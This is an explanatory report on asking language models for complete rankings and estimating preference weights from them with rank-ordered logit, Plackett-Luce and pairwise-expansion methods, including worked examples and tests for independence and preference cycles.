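# Complete rankings from language models as evidence of preference weights and as survey answers

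## What a complete ranking is and how a model is asked for one

A complete ranking orders every item on a list from most to least preferred, without ties. Market researchers and transport economists have collected such rankings from people for decades because statistical models can use them to estimate preference weights, such as how much ten minutes less on the road matters compared with a dollar more in tolls. More recently, researchers have begun asking large language models for complete rankings too.

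Suppose someone gives a model six job offers, labeled A to F, and asks it to rank them. The model returns C, A, F, B, E, D. The offers are the *alternatives*, and the features on which they differ (salary, commute, days at home) are their *attributes*.

Six offers make 15 pairs (6 × 5 / 2), and the list shows which offer ranked higher in each. If the model had named only its favourite, C, the answer would have shown its preference in just the five pairs that contain C. Rating six offers on a 1-to-5 scale must produce at least one tie, and a respondent can even give every offer a 4. Ranking prevents such ties, which is one reason *Dynamic Surveys* (2026), a design for surveys of people, has respondents rate clusters of opinions and then rank them on a separate page.

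The 15 comparisons are not independent evidence, though, because listing C above A and A above F also puts C above F. A list is therefore always transitive, so it can't show whether a model would pick C over A, A over F and then F over C if asked about each pair separately.

A ranking also says nothing about strength. The order C, A, F, B, E, D looks the same whether C won by a hair or by a mile. And it has no room for indifference, as Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, show with a homely example. A person who wants to stay dry may not care whether they take a raincoat or an umbrella, but would take either over a jacket. A strict ranking has to put one of the two on top. An assistant that works from a ranking with the raincoat first will then recommend the raincoat every time, for no reason the user would recognise. (Forced choices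 between two options hide indifference too, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) found.)

### Utility, runs and rank correlation

Economists describe choices with a *utility*, which assigns each alternative a score so that the one with the higher score is chosen. Infinitely many utilities fit any complete ranking of a finite list, because the only requirement is that $U(i) > U(j)$ exactly when $i$ ranks above $j$. For example, the scores 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1000, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 both reproduce the job ranking. Inferring meaningful distances between alternatives from their order requires further assumptions about how choices are made.

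None of this requires the model to contain anything like a score. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) say explicitly that by a model's preferences they mean only that its behaviour can be explained *as if* preference orderings had generated it. This report likewise uses "preference" to mean a regularity in answers. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of numbers below 1,000 and asked, in 50 wordings, which number the model preferred. The models chose the larger number between 70% of the time (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 79% (Claude Haiku 4.5). This preference is strong and reproducible, but few people would conclude from it that Claude Haiku 4.5 wants large numbers. Rankings don't settle whether a language model wants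 anything at all.

A regularity only shows up when a question is repeated, so the basic unit of data is the *run*, a fresh query with no memory of earlier ones. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) also reshuffle the alternatives for every run so that no item benefits from always being listed first. Runs can differ even when the prompt doesn't, because a model draws each fragment of text from a set of probabilities. The *temperature* setting controls that draw. Near 0, the model almost always takes the most likely fragment, and at 1 it samples from the unadjusted probabilities. Even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) used it in their sorting experiments in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, and still occasionally got slightly different lists from the same prompt. Some newer models no longer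 have a working temperature setting. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, ignores it, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*.

To measure how far two runs agree, researchers compute a rank correlation, a number from -1 (exact reversal) to 1 (identical order). Take four offers. One run gives A, B, C, D and another gives A, C, D, B. Of the six pairs, the runs agree on four (A–B, A–C, A–D, C–D) and disagree on two (B–C, B–D). Kendall's tau is the agreements minus the disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

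$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{4-2}{6} \approx 0.33$$

Spearman's rho uses positions instead. B moved by two places, C and D by one each and A not at all, so the squared moves sum to 6, and $\rho = 1 - 6 \times 6 / (4 \times 15) = 0.4$. Both figures are low even though the only change is that one offer dropped from second place to last, because a single move has a large effect on these measures when the list is short. Chance matches are also more likely on short lists. Four items have only 24 possible orders, so two random lists match perfectly one time in 24. When one of the two orderings contains ties, as ratings do, researchers usually use a variant of tau that corrects the denominator for them. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives both formulas.

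### Ways of asking

Requesting the whole list in one answer takes the fewest queries. In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) did this with GPT-4o and 13 driving options from an older survey of human drivers. Each option had a price, a travel time and a note on whether there would be trucks on the road. The prompt described a traveller, listed the options, and asked for the integers from 1 to 13, each used exactly once, with 1 for the most preferred option. It also asked for the reasons on a second line.

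In response to that prompt, GPT-4o wrote the ranks before the reasons, so the written reasons could not shape the ranks. The ranks also had to follow the order of the options, so a reply that starts 11;8;5 means that option 1 came eleventh, option 2 eighth and option 3 fifth. A model that misreads this and lists option numbers from best to worst will still produce 13 different integers from 1 to 13, so a format check will not catch the mistake. Labelling the alternatives with letters removes this ambiguity. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) presents seven shuffled statements under the neutral labels A to G and asks for a ranking in JSON, a standard machine-readable format. That ranking runs from least to most preferable, so the direction still needs care.

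A slower method is to ask for the best item, remove it from the list, and ask again about the rest. Ten items take nine queries, since only one item is left after the ninth. The rank-ordered logit, which Yan and colleagues fitted to rankings they collected in single answers, treats every ranking as if it had been produced this way. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, roughly halve the number of queries by asking for the best and worst remaining items together and filling the list from both ends, so ten items take five queries. They were ranking search results by relevance, not eliciting preferences. On pools of 100 passages, the two-ended method needed 50 queries instead of 98, and for seven of the nine open-weight models they tested, it lowered a ranking-quality score that runs from 0 to 1 by no more than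 0.008. Early mistakes are permanent when items are removed this way, because the model is not asked about those items again.

Best and worst picks can also come from small sets instead of the full list, a method market researchers call best-worst scaling or MaxDiff. A set of four items contains six pairs, and naming the best and the worst settles every pair except the middle two items, as *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) points out. *From Perception to Punchline* (2025) cites a rule of thumb of between $3J/k$ and $5J/k$ sets for $J$ items shown $k$ at a time, which means 8 to 13 queries for ten items shown four at a time. An item's score is usually the number of times it was picked as best minus the number of times it was picked as worst, with the difference divided by the number of times it appeared. These scores do not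 quite give a complete ranking. If every item appears three times, only seven scores are possible, so some of the ten items must tie, and the researcher needs more sets or a rule for breaking ties.

The last method builds the ranking from choices between two items. Ten items make 45 pairs, or 90 queries if each pair appears in both orders. Chawla and colleagues ask each of seven models about every pair several times, in both orders and under four wordings. One way to turn these choices into a ranking is to count wins. Karnysheva and colleagues give an item one point for each alternative it beats and half a point for each draw. This again allows ties, which suits them because they want to keep indifference visible.

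A sorting algorithm can rank ten items without comparing all 45 pairs. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) used a model as the comparison step in heapsort. *JointRank* (2025) estimates that sorting takes about $N \log_2 N$ queries, or 33 for ten items. Merge sort never needs more than 25 for ten items, and no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee fewer than 22. Sorting saves queries by inferring some results from earlier answers. This assumes that the model's answers are transitive, which only the full set of 45 pairs can test.

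| Way of asking | Queries for 10 items | Can it reveal cycles? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list in one answer | 1 | No |
| Best and worst remaining item, repeated | 5 | No |
| Best remaining item, repeated | 9 | No |
| Best and worst from sets of four | 8 to 13 | Partly, where sets overlap |
| Pairs, with a sorting algorithm | about 22 to 33 | No |
| Every pair once | 45 | Yes |
| Every pair in both listing orders | 90 | Yes |

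These numbers are manageable for a single ranking of ten items, but they become a problem when a study needs many rankings. Yan and colleagues crossed six price levels with four travel purposes and 32 traveller profiles, and collected 60 responses for each of the 768 combinations, or about 46,000 lists. Asking about every pair of the 13 options instead would have taken about 3.6 million queries. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), which needed 100 simulated voters to rank 100 statements many times over, estimated that pairwise sorting with gpt-5-mini would cost $1,485 for the full experiment and ruled it out.

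Providers charge by the amount of text, so a method that uses fewer queries can still cost more. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the two-ended method used 50 queries and about 255,000 tokens (the fragments in which models read and write text) per search, because every query repeated all the remaining passages. A heapsort over sets of three used 123 queries but only about 69,000 tokens, although it stopped once it had the top ten.

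Asking a model for a complete ranking in one answer takes the fewest requests, but it doesn't always work. *Finding Common Ground* reports that asking for all 100 statements at once frequently gave "degenerate" rankings, near-copies of some default such as the order in the prompt, even with the most capable models of early 2026. It instead had gpt-5-mini pick the top ten and bottom ten of the remaining statements in each round, for five rounds per voter. Ranking six or ten items is much easier than ranking 100, so this result isn't evidence against one-answer rankings of short lists, but it is a reason to test the format at the intended length.

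### Checking the reply

Before any analysis, each reply must be checked to confirm that it contains every label from the prompt exactly once and no others. Models fail this check by dropping, repeating or inventing items. Karnysheva and colleagues asked three models to rank 40 objects that might lie in a car, in 23 different situations. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 returned a valid list in 7 situations, Gemini Pro in 2 and Llama 2 in none. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025) had models rank products for individual users, and under one style of prompt gpt-4o-mini returned three items or fewer in over 20% of its outputs.

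Those models are old. With a newer model, the share of valid replies depends heavily on how long it reasons before answering. *Finding Common Ground* needed 500 valid replies from gpt-5-mini. At the lowest reasoning effort, this took 1,307 queries, so about six in ten replies were invalid. It took 567 queries at the next level and roughly 500 at medium effort. People rarely give invalid answers, at least on an easier task. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), where respondents each rated eight short descriptions, between 0.2% and 0.8% of human answers were invalid.

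How a researcher handles a broken reply can affect the results. *Finding Common Ground* asks again, up to 20 times. That is reasonable when failures are rare, but if a model fails more often on some lists than others, the remaining rankings are no longer a fair sample of its answers. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* allowed five retries and then filled in a random order, which adds noise. Li and colleagues fall back on the original search ranking. This makes sense in a search engine, where the original ranking carries information about relevance, but it would be a bad idea in a study of preferences, where it would add the researcher's own listing order to the data. The safest course is to retry under unchanged settings, fill in nothing, and publish the number of failures.

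A well-formed list can still be badly sorted. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman asked GPT-4.1 to put historical events in chronological order, after confirming that the model knew the year of each. With ten events, it got the exact order in only a tenth of the trials, but Kendall's tau averaged 0.88 because it got the broad sequence right and misplaced only a few items. In a ranking of job offers, which has no right answer, the same errors could be mistaken for preferences. GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort made no ordering errors at any length they tried, so the problem has shrunk. An easy way to check for it is to have the model sort a list with a known order, in the same format and at the same length.

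### Describing the model or standing in for people

Researchers collect these answers for two purposes, which require different evidence. One is to describe the models themselves, as Jung and colleagues did. They gave six commercial models a library of 200 constraints on a story and, in their main condition, asked them to select 20 rather than rank all 200. The models chose constraints on style 1.78 times as often as constraints on events. This finding uses no human data and doesn't need any, but the pattern must hold when the order of the list, the wording and the run change. The same requirement applies to the models' own answers in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), where they sorted 140 moral statements by importance.

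Yan and colleagues tested whether a model could stand in for travellers, so their prompts gave GPT-4o a persona, such as a man in his twenties with a high-school education who earns $15 an hour. They then compared the results with estimates from human drivers. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* takes a similar approach. Its prompts repeat the human questionnaire word for word, except that they omit the number of descriptions to come and add an instruction to answer with a number only. A stable pattern in the model's answers is not enough for this purpose, because only data from people can support a claim about people.

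If a model ranks the job offers C, A, F, B, E, D on a thousand runs, even when the offers are reshuffled and reworded, that is good evidence about the model, but the ranking may not resemble any real job-seeker's. A model's average order over many runs might also match that of a human sample even though its single answers vary far more, or far less, than people's answers do.

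## How preference weights are computed from rankings

A single ranking doesn't show how strongly a model prefers one alternative to another, but repeated rankings can, because alternatives swap places more often when the model values them similarly. If a model ranks A above B in 95 runs out of 100, the gap between them is probably wider than if it does so in 55. The rank-ordered logit can estimate these gaps, but it requires an assumption about what causes the swaps.

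### From utilities to the probability of an order

Economists write the utility of each alternative as a systematic part plus a random error:

$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The systematic part $V_i$ stays the same from run to run, while the error $\varepsilon_i$ changes. The error can include gaps in what the analyst knows about the chooser and real variation in preferences (Betancourt, 2026, *Discrete Choice Modeling*). With a language model, it also includes the random sampling of text. Each run's ranking lists the alternatives from highest total to lowest.

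To calculate choice probabilities, the researcher has to pick a distribution for the errors. The logit uses independent errors from the Gumbel distribution, which has one peak and a longer tail on the high side. A Gumbel error falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. The main reason to choose this distribution is convenience, since it gives a closed formula for the choice probabilities and, as Betancourt notes, most closely related distributions do not.

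Offer A comes first if its utility takes some value $u$ and all the other utilities fall below $u$. Adding up over every possible $u$ gives

$$P(A \text{ first}) = \int e^{-(u-V_A)} \prod_j \exp\left(-e^{-(u-V_j)}\right) du = e^{V_A} \int e^{-u} \exp\left(-e^{-u} \sum_j e^{V_j}\right) du$$

Substituting $t = e^{-u}$ turns the last integral into $\int_0^\infty e^{-tS}\,dt = 1/S$, where $S$ is the sum of $e^{V_j}$ over the whole list. What remains is the logit formula:

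$$P(A \text{ first}) = \frac{e^{V_A}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

For the second place, the same formula applies to the offers that are left, and likewise for every place after that. The probability of a complete ranking $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_m$ is the product of these steps:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_m) = \prod_{i=1}^{m-1} \frac{e^{V_{y_i}}}{\sum_{k=i}^{m} e^{V_{y_k}}}$$

If three offers have systematic utilities of 1.0 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, their exponentials are 2.718, 1.649 and 1, which sum to 5.367. A comes first with probability 2.718 / 5.367 = 0.506. B then ranks above C with probability 1.649 / 2.649 = 0.622. The order A, B, C therefore has a probability of 0.506 × 0.622, or about 0.315, the highest of the six possible orders.

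The formula doesn't require a language model to choose step by step like this, and a model that writes the whole list in one answer may not. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) restates Yellott's 1977 result that adding one Gumbel error to each item's utility and sorting the totals once gives exactly the same probabilities as choosing in steps. With normally distributed errors, the two procedures generally give different probabilities.

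However, the direction of ranking matters. If a respondent ranks from the bottom up, picking the worst remaining offer each time by the same rule with the signs reversed, the probability of the order A, C, B rises from 0.191 to 0.225. A researcher whose prompt asks for the least preferred item first should decide which version to fit, because the two versions can produce different weights from the same data.

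In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom that links choices from a small set to choices from a larger one. Goodman and Nguyen point out that this axiom, together with another of his postulates, about rankings, implies the product formula. Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, defined probability distributions over all $r!$ orders of $r$ objects, with up to $r! - 1$ parameters, and applied them to votes in elections. The simple version, with one weight per object, is now called the Plackett-Luce model. In 1981, Beggs, Cardell and Hausman used rankings of hypothetical vehicles, each described by its attributes, to study the potential demand for electric cars. Their version, in which utility depends on attributes, is the rank-ordered logit.

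### Adding attributes and fitting the weights

With attributes, each offer's systematic utility becomes a weighted sum. Suppose the weights are 0.8 per $10,000 of salary and -0.4 per ten minutes of commuting:

| Offer | Salary | Commute | Systematic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60,000 | 25 minutes | 4.8 - 1.0 = 3.8 |
| B | $61,250 | 40 minutes | 4.9 - 1.6 = 3.3 |
| C | $50,000 | 30 minutes | 4.0 - 1.2 = 2.8 |

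B pays the most, but A is more likely to rank first, because an extra $1,250 does not make up for 15 more minutes on the road. Under these weights, ten more minutes lowers utility by 0.4 units and $10,000 more pay raises it by 0.8, so $5,000 makes up for ten minutes. An offer with ten more minutes and $5,000 more pay has the same chances as the original against everything else on the list. Betancourt calls such a pair perfect replacements.

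In practice, the researcher has the rankings and wants the weights. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which finds the weights under which the observed rankings would have been most probable. If $x_i$ holds the attributes of alternative $i$ and $\beta$ the weights, each ranking adds the following to the total that the software maximises:

$$\ell(\beta) = \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \left[ \beta \cdot x_{y_i} - \ln \sum_{k=i}^{m} e^{\beta \cdot x_{y_k}} \right]$$

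The software starts with a guess at the weights. At each step of each ranking, it compares the salary of the chosen offer with the average salary that the current weights predict. If the chosen offers pay more than predicted overall, it raises the salary weight. It stops when the predictions match the chosen offers on average for every attribute. The likelihood function has no local maxima below its global maximum, so the starting guess doesn't affect the result.

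When there are only two alternatives and A beats C in 73 runs out of 100, the best estimate of the gap between their preference weights is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 0.99. If A wins all 100, the best estimate is infinite, and the software will either fail or report a very large number. This is rare with human samples but can easily happen with a language model that gives the same answer every time.

Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, shows that the rank-ordered logit has the same likelihood as the Cox model, which medical researchers use to relate patients' characteristics to their risk of death. Each time a patient dies, the Cox formula gives the probability that it was this patient rather than another who was still alive. The same formula applies to a ranking if the offers are treated as patients who die in order of rank, starting with the top offer.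 Ordinary software for Cox regression can therefore fit a rank-ordered logit, as long as it treats each ranking as a separate group of patients.

The likelihood applies the same weights to every place on the list, even if respondents order the lower ranks less carefully. It includes only the attributes that the researcher puts in, so any effect of an offer's position in the prompt needs its own term.

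### Differences, scale and ratios

The three offers in the table have utilities of 3.8, 3.3 and 2.8, each 2.8 higher than in the earlier example (1.0, 0.5 and 0). Both sets give the order A, B, C a probability of 0.315, because adding a constant to every utility multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same number, which cancels. The rankings therefore provide information only about differences in utility, not its level. In a Plackett-Luce model, researchers usually handle this by setting one alternative's utility to zero and measuring the others relative to it. A weight of zero then means that an alternative is valued the same as the reference, not that it is worthless.

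If a prompt tells the model to answer as a 50-year-old, the persona's age adds the same amount to the value of every offer and drops out. Age can affect the ranking only by changing the weight of something else, such as commuting, and the researcher has to include that combination explicitly. The number of alternatives also limits how many weights can be estimated. Three fixed offers provide only two independent differences in value, so the researcher can estimate at most two attribute weights, however many times the model ranks the offers. The 13 driving options that Yan and colleagues used allow at most 12.

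So far the Gumbel errors have had a fixed spread. If the spread is $\sigma$ times as large, every $V$ in the formula becomes $V/\sigma$, so strong preferences with a lot of noise produce the same rankings as weak preferences with little noise. Because the data cannot separate the two, software sets $\sigma$ to 1. By the variance formula in the textbook chapter *The Multinomial Logit Model*, errors of that size have a standard deviation of about 1.28. A salary weight of 0.8 thus means that $10,000 moves an offer by about 0.6 standard deviations of the noise, so the weight measures the importance of salary only relative to the noise.

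Imagine two language models with the same underlying preferences over A, B and C, one of which has errors twice as large:

| Order | Probability, normal errors | Probability, errors twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.315 | 0.236 |
| A, C, B | 0.191 | 0.184 |
| B, A, C | 0.225 | 0.203 |
| B, C, A | 0.083 | 0.123 |
| C, A, B | 0.116 | 0.143 |
| C, B, A | 0.070 | 0.111 |

The logit fitted to the noisier model's rankings gives a salary weight of 0.4 and a commuting weight of -0.2. A researcher who compared this 0.4 with the first model's 0.8 would wrongly conclude that salary has half as much influence on the second model's preferences. A different temperature setting could be enough to cause the noise. When the answer is a single label, doubling the temperature halves the log-odds between any two labels, which shrinks the estimated weights.

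The ratio of the weights does not depend on $\sigma$, which appears in both weights and cancels, so ten minutes are worth $5,000 in either model. Comparisons between models, or between a model and people, should therefore use ratios such as dollars per minute. However, if the salary weight is close to zero, the dollar value of ten minutes becomes huge and very uncertain. Researchers can also analyse several choosers together, fixing the error spread of one and estimating the others' spreads relative to it, as Betancourt describes. For two language models, this works only if the researcher assumes that both have the same preferences apart from the noise, which is often the question being studied.

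### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

In the logit formula, the odds of choosing A over B are $e^{V_A - V_B}$, or 1.65 in the example. C does not appear in this expression, so the odds stay at 1.65 whether C is a good offer, a bad one, or absent. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

This property is very convenient when it holds. Betancourt shows that the choice probabilities for the full list then determine those for every shorter list, so a researcher can combine rankings of different sets of offers in one analysis. But it also produces a famously absurd result. Suppose half of all commuters drive and half take a blue bus, and the company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. If commuters don't care about color, the bus riders should split evenly between the two buses, leaving 50% of commuters in cars and 25% on each bus. Under the logit, the odds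 of car against blue bus must stay at one to one, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each of the three options gets a third of commuters. The logit therefore predicts that a third of drivers will switch to a bus when the only new option is a different color.

The problem is that the logit model assumes independent errors, although whatever makes someone like the blue bus on a given morning also makes them like the red one.

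A simple test of whether the errors are independent is to add a near-duplicate to the job list, such as an offer A2 that is identical to A except that the desk is on another floor. Under the logit, B's share of first places should fall from 0.307 to 0.204. If the model treats A and A2 as essentially the same job, B should keep its 0.307 while A and A2 split A's original 0.506. Running the list with and without A2 will show which prediction is closer. Complete rankings also show how often A and A2 are ranked next to each other. Under the logit, this should happen in only 59% of runs, not much more than the 50% expected if the four offers were shuffled at random. If it happens in nearly every run, the errors are not independent.

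A ranking can fail this test and still satisfy a weaker kind of independence, in which the order of any two items does not depend on the rest of the list. For example, if A and A2 always move together, A beats B in 62% of rankings whether or not A2 is on the list, but adding A2 changes the odds of coming first. The logit requires a stronger kind, Luce's independence. Li, Nicholls and colleagues draw a similar distinction. It matters for the choice of method, because an analysis that uses only pairs needs only the weaker kind.

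When the strong version fails, the easiest remedy is to remove near-duplicates from the list. If they have to stay, the nested logit can handle them by treating similar alternatives as a group. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, works this out for the buses. If each bus has utility $V$, the pair together is worth

$$V_{\text{bus}} = V + \frac{1}{\mu_b} \ln 2$$

where $\mu_b$ is larger the more alike the buses are. When $\mu_b$ is very large, the second bus adds nothing and the drivers stay in their cars. When $\mu_b$ is 1 (with the same error spread of 1 for the choice between car and bus), the formula reduces to the ordinary logit and its three equal shares. To learn which pattern holds, Betancourt warns, choices from one fixed set are not enough, so the researcher has to vary what is on offer.

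Mixing different kinds of respondents causes a related problem, even if each of them follows the logit. Nagpal argues that the Plackett-Luce model is likely to misestimate preferences on polarising subjects. For example, if half of the rankings are A, B, C and the other half are C, B, A, the best-fitting Plackett-Luce weights are 0 for A and C and 0.35 for B. These weights make B the favourite, with a 41% chance of coming first, even though B never came first in the data. Rankings pooled from several language models, or from one model under several personas, could easily have this structure, so the groups are worth fitting separately before combining them.

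### Expanding rankings into pairs

*Ranked-choice conjoint experiments* (Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis, 2026) develops another way to analyse rankings, for surveys of people, that doesn't assume Gumbel errors. In a conjoint experiment, respondents usually choose between two profiles, such as candidates for office, whose attributes the researcher has set at random. The researcher then estimates the average marginal component effect, which is how much a particular attribute value raises a profile's chance of being chosen compared with a baseline value, averaged over all the other attributes and opponents. If candidates with experience in Congress won 55% of their comparisons and candidates with no experience won 45%, the effect would be ten percentage points.

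Robinson and colleagues instead have respondents rank several profiles, and then split each ranking into all its possible pairs, so a ranking of four profiles gives six pairs. Each pair becomes two rows of data, with a 1 for the profile that ranked higher and a 0 for the other, making 12 rows. An ordinary linear regression of the ones and zeros on the attributes then estimates the attributes' effects.

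This is less elaborate than it sounds. A profile that comes second out of four beats two of its three opponents, so its three rows average 2/3. Running the regression on the 12 rows is algebraically the same as running it on four numbers, the share of opponents that each profile beat: 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. In general, a profile with rank $R$ out of $K$ scores $(K-R)/(K-1)$. These scores vary less than the ones and zeros of a simple choice, and each round contains more profiles, so the estimates become more precise. For the same number of respondents and rounds, theory gives

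$$\frac{\text{variance with rankings of } K}{\text{variance with pairs}} = \frac{2(K+1)}{3K(K-1)}$$

With $K = 4$ this is 5/18. Standard errors are the square root of the variance, so they should be 47% smaller.

Two experiments on the survey platform Prolific tested this in June 2024. The 2,211 participants judged candidates for the US House of Representatives and proposals for the federal budget. One group chose between two profiles six times and the other ranked three profiles four times, so everyone saw 12 profiles per topic. Ranking reduced standard errors by 12% for candidates and 13% for budgets. Robinson and colleagues compare this with a theoretical gain of 33%, but that figure assumes equal numbers of rounds. With four rounds against six, their formula gives only about 18%, so the observed gains were closer to the theory than they suggest.

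The second experiment, in April 2025, had 2,837 people judge candidates in four rounds of two, four or six profiles:

| Profiles per round | Reduction in standard errors, theory | Reduction, observed | Mismatch when a pair was repeated alone | Mismatch when a pair was repeated with a new third profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | 13% | 19% |
| 4 | 47% | 42% | 22% | 22% |
| 6 | 61% | 55% | 22% | 25% |

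Some of this gain comes from showing people more profiles. To remove that advantage, Robinson and colleagues compared one round of six profiles with three rounds of two, and the standard errors were still 30% smaller with the round of six. The estimated effects hardly changed. None of the 20 coefficients differed significantly between two and four profiles. Two differed between two and six profiles, and about one would be expected to by chance. Ranking four profiles took people about twice as long as choosing between two, but still gave more precision per minute.

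Six profiles yield 30 rows, but the pairs within a ranking are not independent evidence, so treating all 30 as separate observations in a regression makes the standard errors far too small. Clustering the standard errors corrects this by allowing all the rows from one respondent to be correlated. This adjustment made the standard errors 1.05 times as large with two profiles and 1.78 times as large with six, so the unclustered standard errors in the six-profile group were 44% too small. For a language model, all rows from one run belong in the same cluster at the very least, and repeated runs of one model are not equivalent to separate respondents.

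The last two columns of the table come from tests of the method's assumptions. In the transitivity test, respondents chose between two profiles they had ranked earlier, and the researchers checked whether the choice agreed with that ranking. In the independence test, respondents ranked two other earlier profiles together with a new third one, and the researchers checked whether the original two kept their order.

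A mismatch on these tests can occur even when both assumptions hold. For example, if someone ranked offers A and B from the worked example twice, with new Gumbel errors each time, the two answers would disagree 47% of the time. People who had only chosen between pairs contradicted themselves 13% of the time, so ranking added about nine percentage points. The group that saw two profiles per round may also offer the clearest evidence on independence. Its members reversed their choice on a repeated pair 13% of the time when the pair appeared alone and 19% of the time when a third profile appeared beside it. This suggests that the third profile had a modest influence, although the two tests used different pairs and a different format.

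Leaving out everyone who failed either test barely changed the estimates. This is reassuring, but one pair per test will miss many inconsistent people. Randomly assigning attributes protects the estimates better, because it makes the other profiles in a round unrelated to the attributes of a given pair, so their influence tends to average out. That influence biases the result only when it interacts with the pair's attributes, for example if experience counts for more when all the other candidates belong to one party. A fixed list of job offers or value statements lacks this protection.

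Robinson and colleagues recommend four profiles for most purposes, because four give most of the precision and the independence mismatches are only slightly above the baseline. This advice reflects the patience of human respondents, so it doesn't necessarily apply to language models, but the researchers' tests do, and they take only two extra queries each time.

Expanding rankings into pairs is also common in training language models. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) describes how the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, had people rank several responses to each prompt, then split each ranking into all its pairs. The paper warns that such reductions can distort preferences and discard information. This is certainly true when a developer keeps only the best and worst responses. If the developer keeps all the pairs and groups the rows by ranking,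 no information is lost, because the pairs can be used to rebuild the order.

If the logit's assumptions hold, the rank-ordered logit and the pair method use the same underlying odds. Adding the probabilities of the three orders that place A above B gives 0.622, the same as the formula gives for A and B alone. The rank-ordered logit yields trade-offs such as dollars per minute directly, and it works with fixed lists. The pair method makes weaker assumptions but relies heavily on randomised attributes. The size of the errors affects both methods' estimates. With errors twice as large, offer A's chance of ranking above C drops from 73% to 62%, so the percentage-point effects shrink too.

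### Fitting the model to rankings by language models

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) used the Plackett-Luce model to measure how strongly a text supports or opposes a value such as benevolence. For each of 32 values, they collected up to 10,000 short texts and had language models, including Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, judge which of two texts supported the value more. Each text was compared with 30 others chosen at random. A text's score for a value is its fitted weight, rescaled to run from -10 to 10.

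These weights describe the texts, not what the language models prefer. A model that ranks "rescuing people" above "ignoring an old lady who fell" on benevolence is judging the texts, and it could give the same ranking whatever it would choose itself. To estimate the model's own preference weights, a researcher would have to ask which text it prefers, and could then compute the weights with the same mathematics.

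Kim and colleagues found that scores computed from rankings were more consistent than direct ratings, in which a model gives a number between -10 and 10. Different models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value in 48% of cases with direct ratings and 29% with rankings. The average variance between models fell from 12.6 to 2.1, and rewording the prompt changed the scores by 2.3 points, compared with 3.6 for the ratings. Rankings also agreed better with existing human labels, putting 84.2% of pairs in the right order compared with 77.4%. Some of this improvement probably doesn't come from ranking itself. A score based on dozens of comparisons is bound to be steadier than a single rating, and the rescaling removes any tendency to give high numbers to everything.

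To score a new text, such as a chatbot's reply, Gemma-3-27B ranks it with three different sets of five texts from the database, one set at a time. The database texts keep their known scores, so the new text's score is the only unknown in the likelihood. Rankings of six worked better than pairs for this task. Their scores stabilized faster for the same number of comparisons, and three rankings came within one point of the result from much longer lists. For building the database, however, pairs matched the human labels better than rankings of five, so the best list length evidently depends on the task.

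The limits on differences and scale apply here too. The zero point is the average text in the collection rather than a neutral one, so the balance of supportive and opposing texts matters. Each value has its own scale, so Kim and colleagues caution against treating a 6 on benevolence and a 6 on power as equal amounts. Stretching the scores also changes the implied noise. If the database scores are put back into the formula as utilities, a gap of four points implies that the higher-scoring text wins 98% of the time. Checking whether Gemma-3-27B is that consistent would require looking at the data.

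Kim and colleagues take a relaxed view of independence. They argue that cycles and context effects mostly arise between texts of similar strength, and that the model responds by giving those texts similar scores. This is a fair argument for random inconsistencies, which cancel over hundreds of thousands of comparisons, but a consistent bias remains, and more comparisons will only make the wrong score look more precise.

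## Whether one consistent ordering lies behind the answers

The rank-ordered logit assumes that the same weights lie behind every run and that only the noise changes. Complete rankings make this assumption look safer than it is, because a list can't contradict itself. Consider a model that compares job offers by counting the attributes on which each is better:

| Offer | Salary | Commute | Days at home |
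|---|---|---|---|
| A | $70,000 | 40 minutes | 2 |
| B | $65,000 | 20 minutes | 1 |
| C | $60,000 | 30 minutes | 3 |

Suppose job offer A beats B on salary and days at home, B beats C on salary and commute, and C beats A on commute and days at home. If a model compares two offers at a time and picks the one that is better on more attributes, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. A complete ranking has to put one offer first. If the model settles on A, B, C, a thousand runs will all return that list, even though no single ordering fits its pairwise choices.

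### Designs that expose a cycle

A researcher can test for a cycle by asking about A–B, B–C and A–C in separate runs, or by asking for rankings of overlapping subsets. If the model ranks A, B and D in one run, B, C and D in another, and A, C and D in a third, each of the three pairs comes from a different list, so the answers can form a cycle. A researcher who already has complete rankings can use the two checks from the ranked-choice conjoint study, repeating some pairs on their own and others with new offers added.

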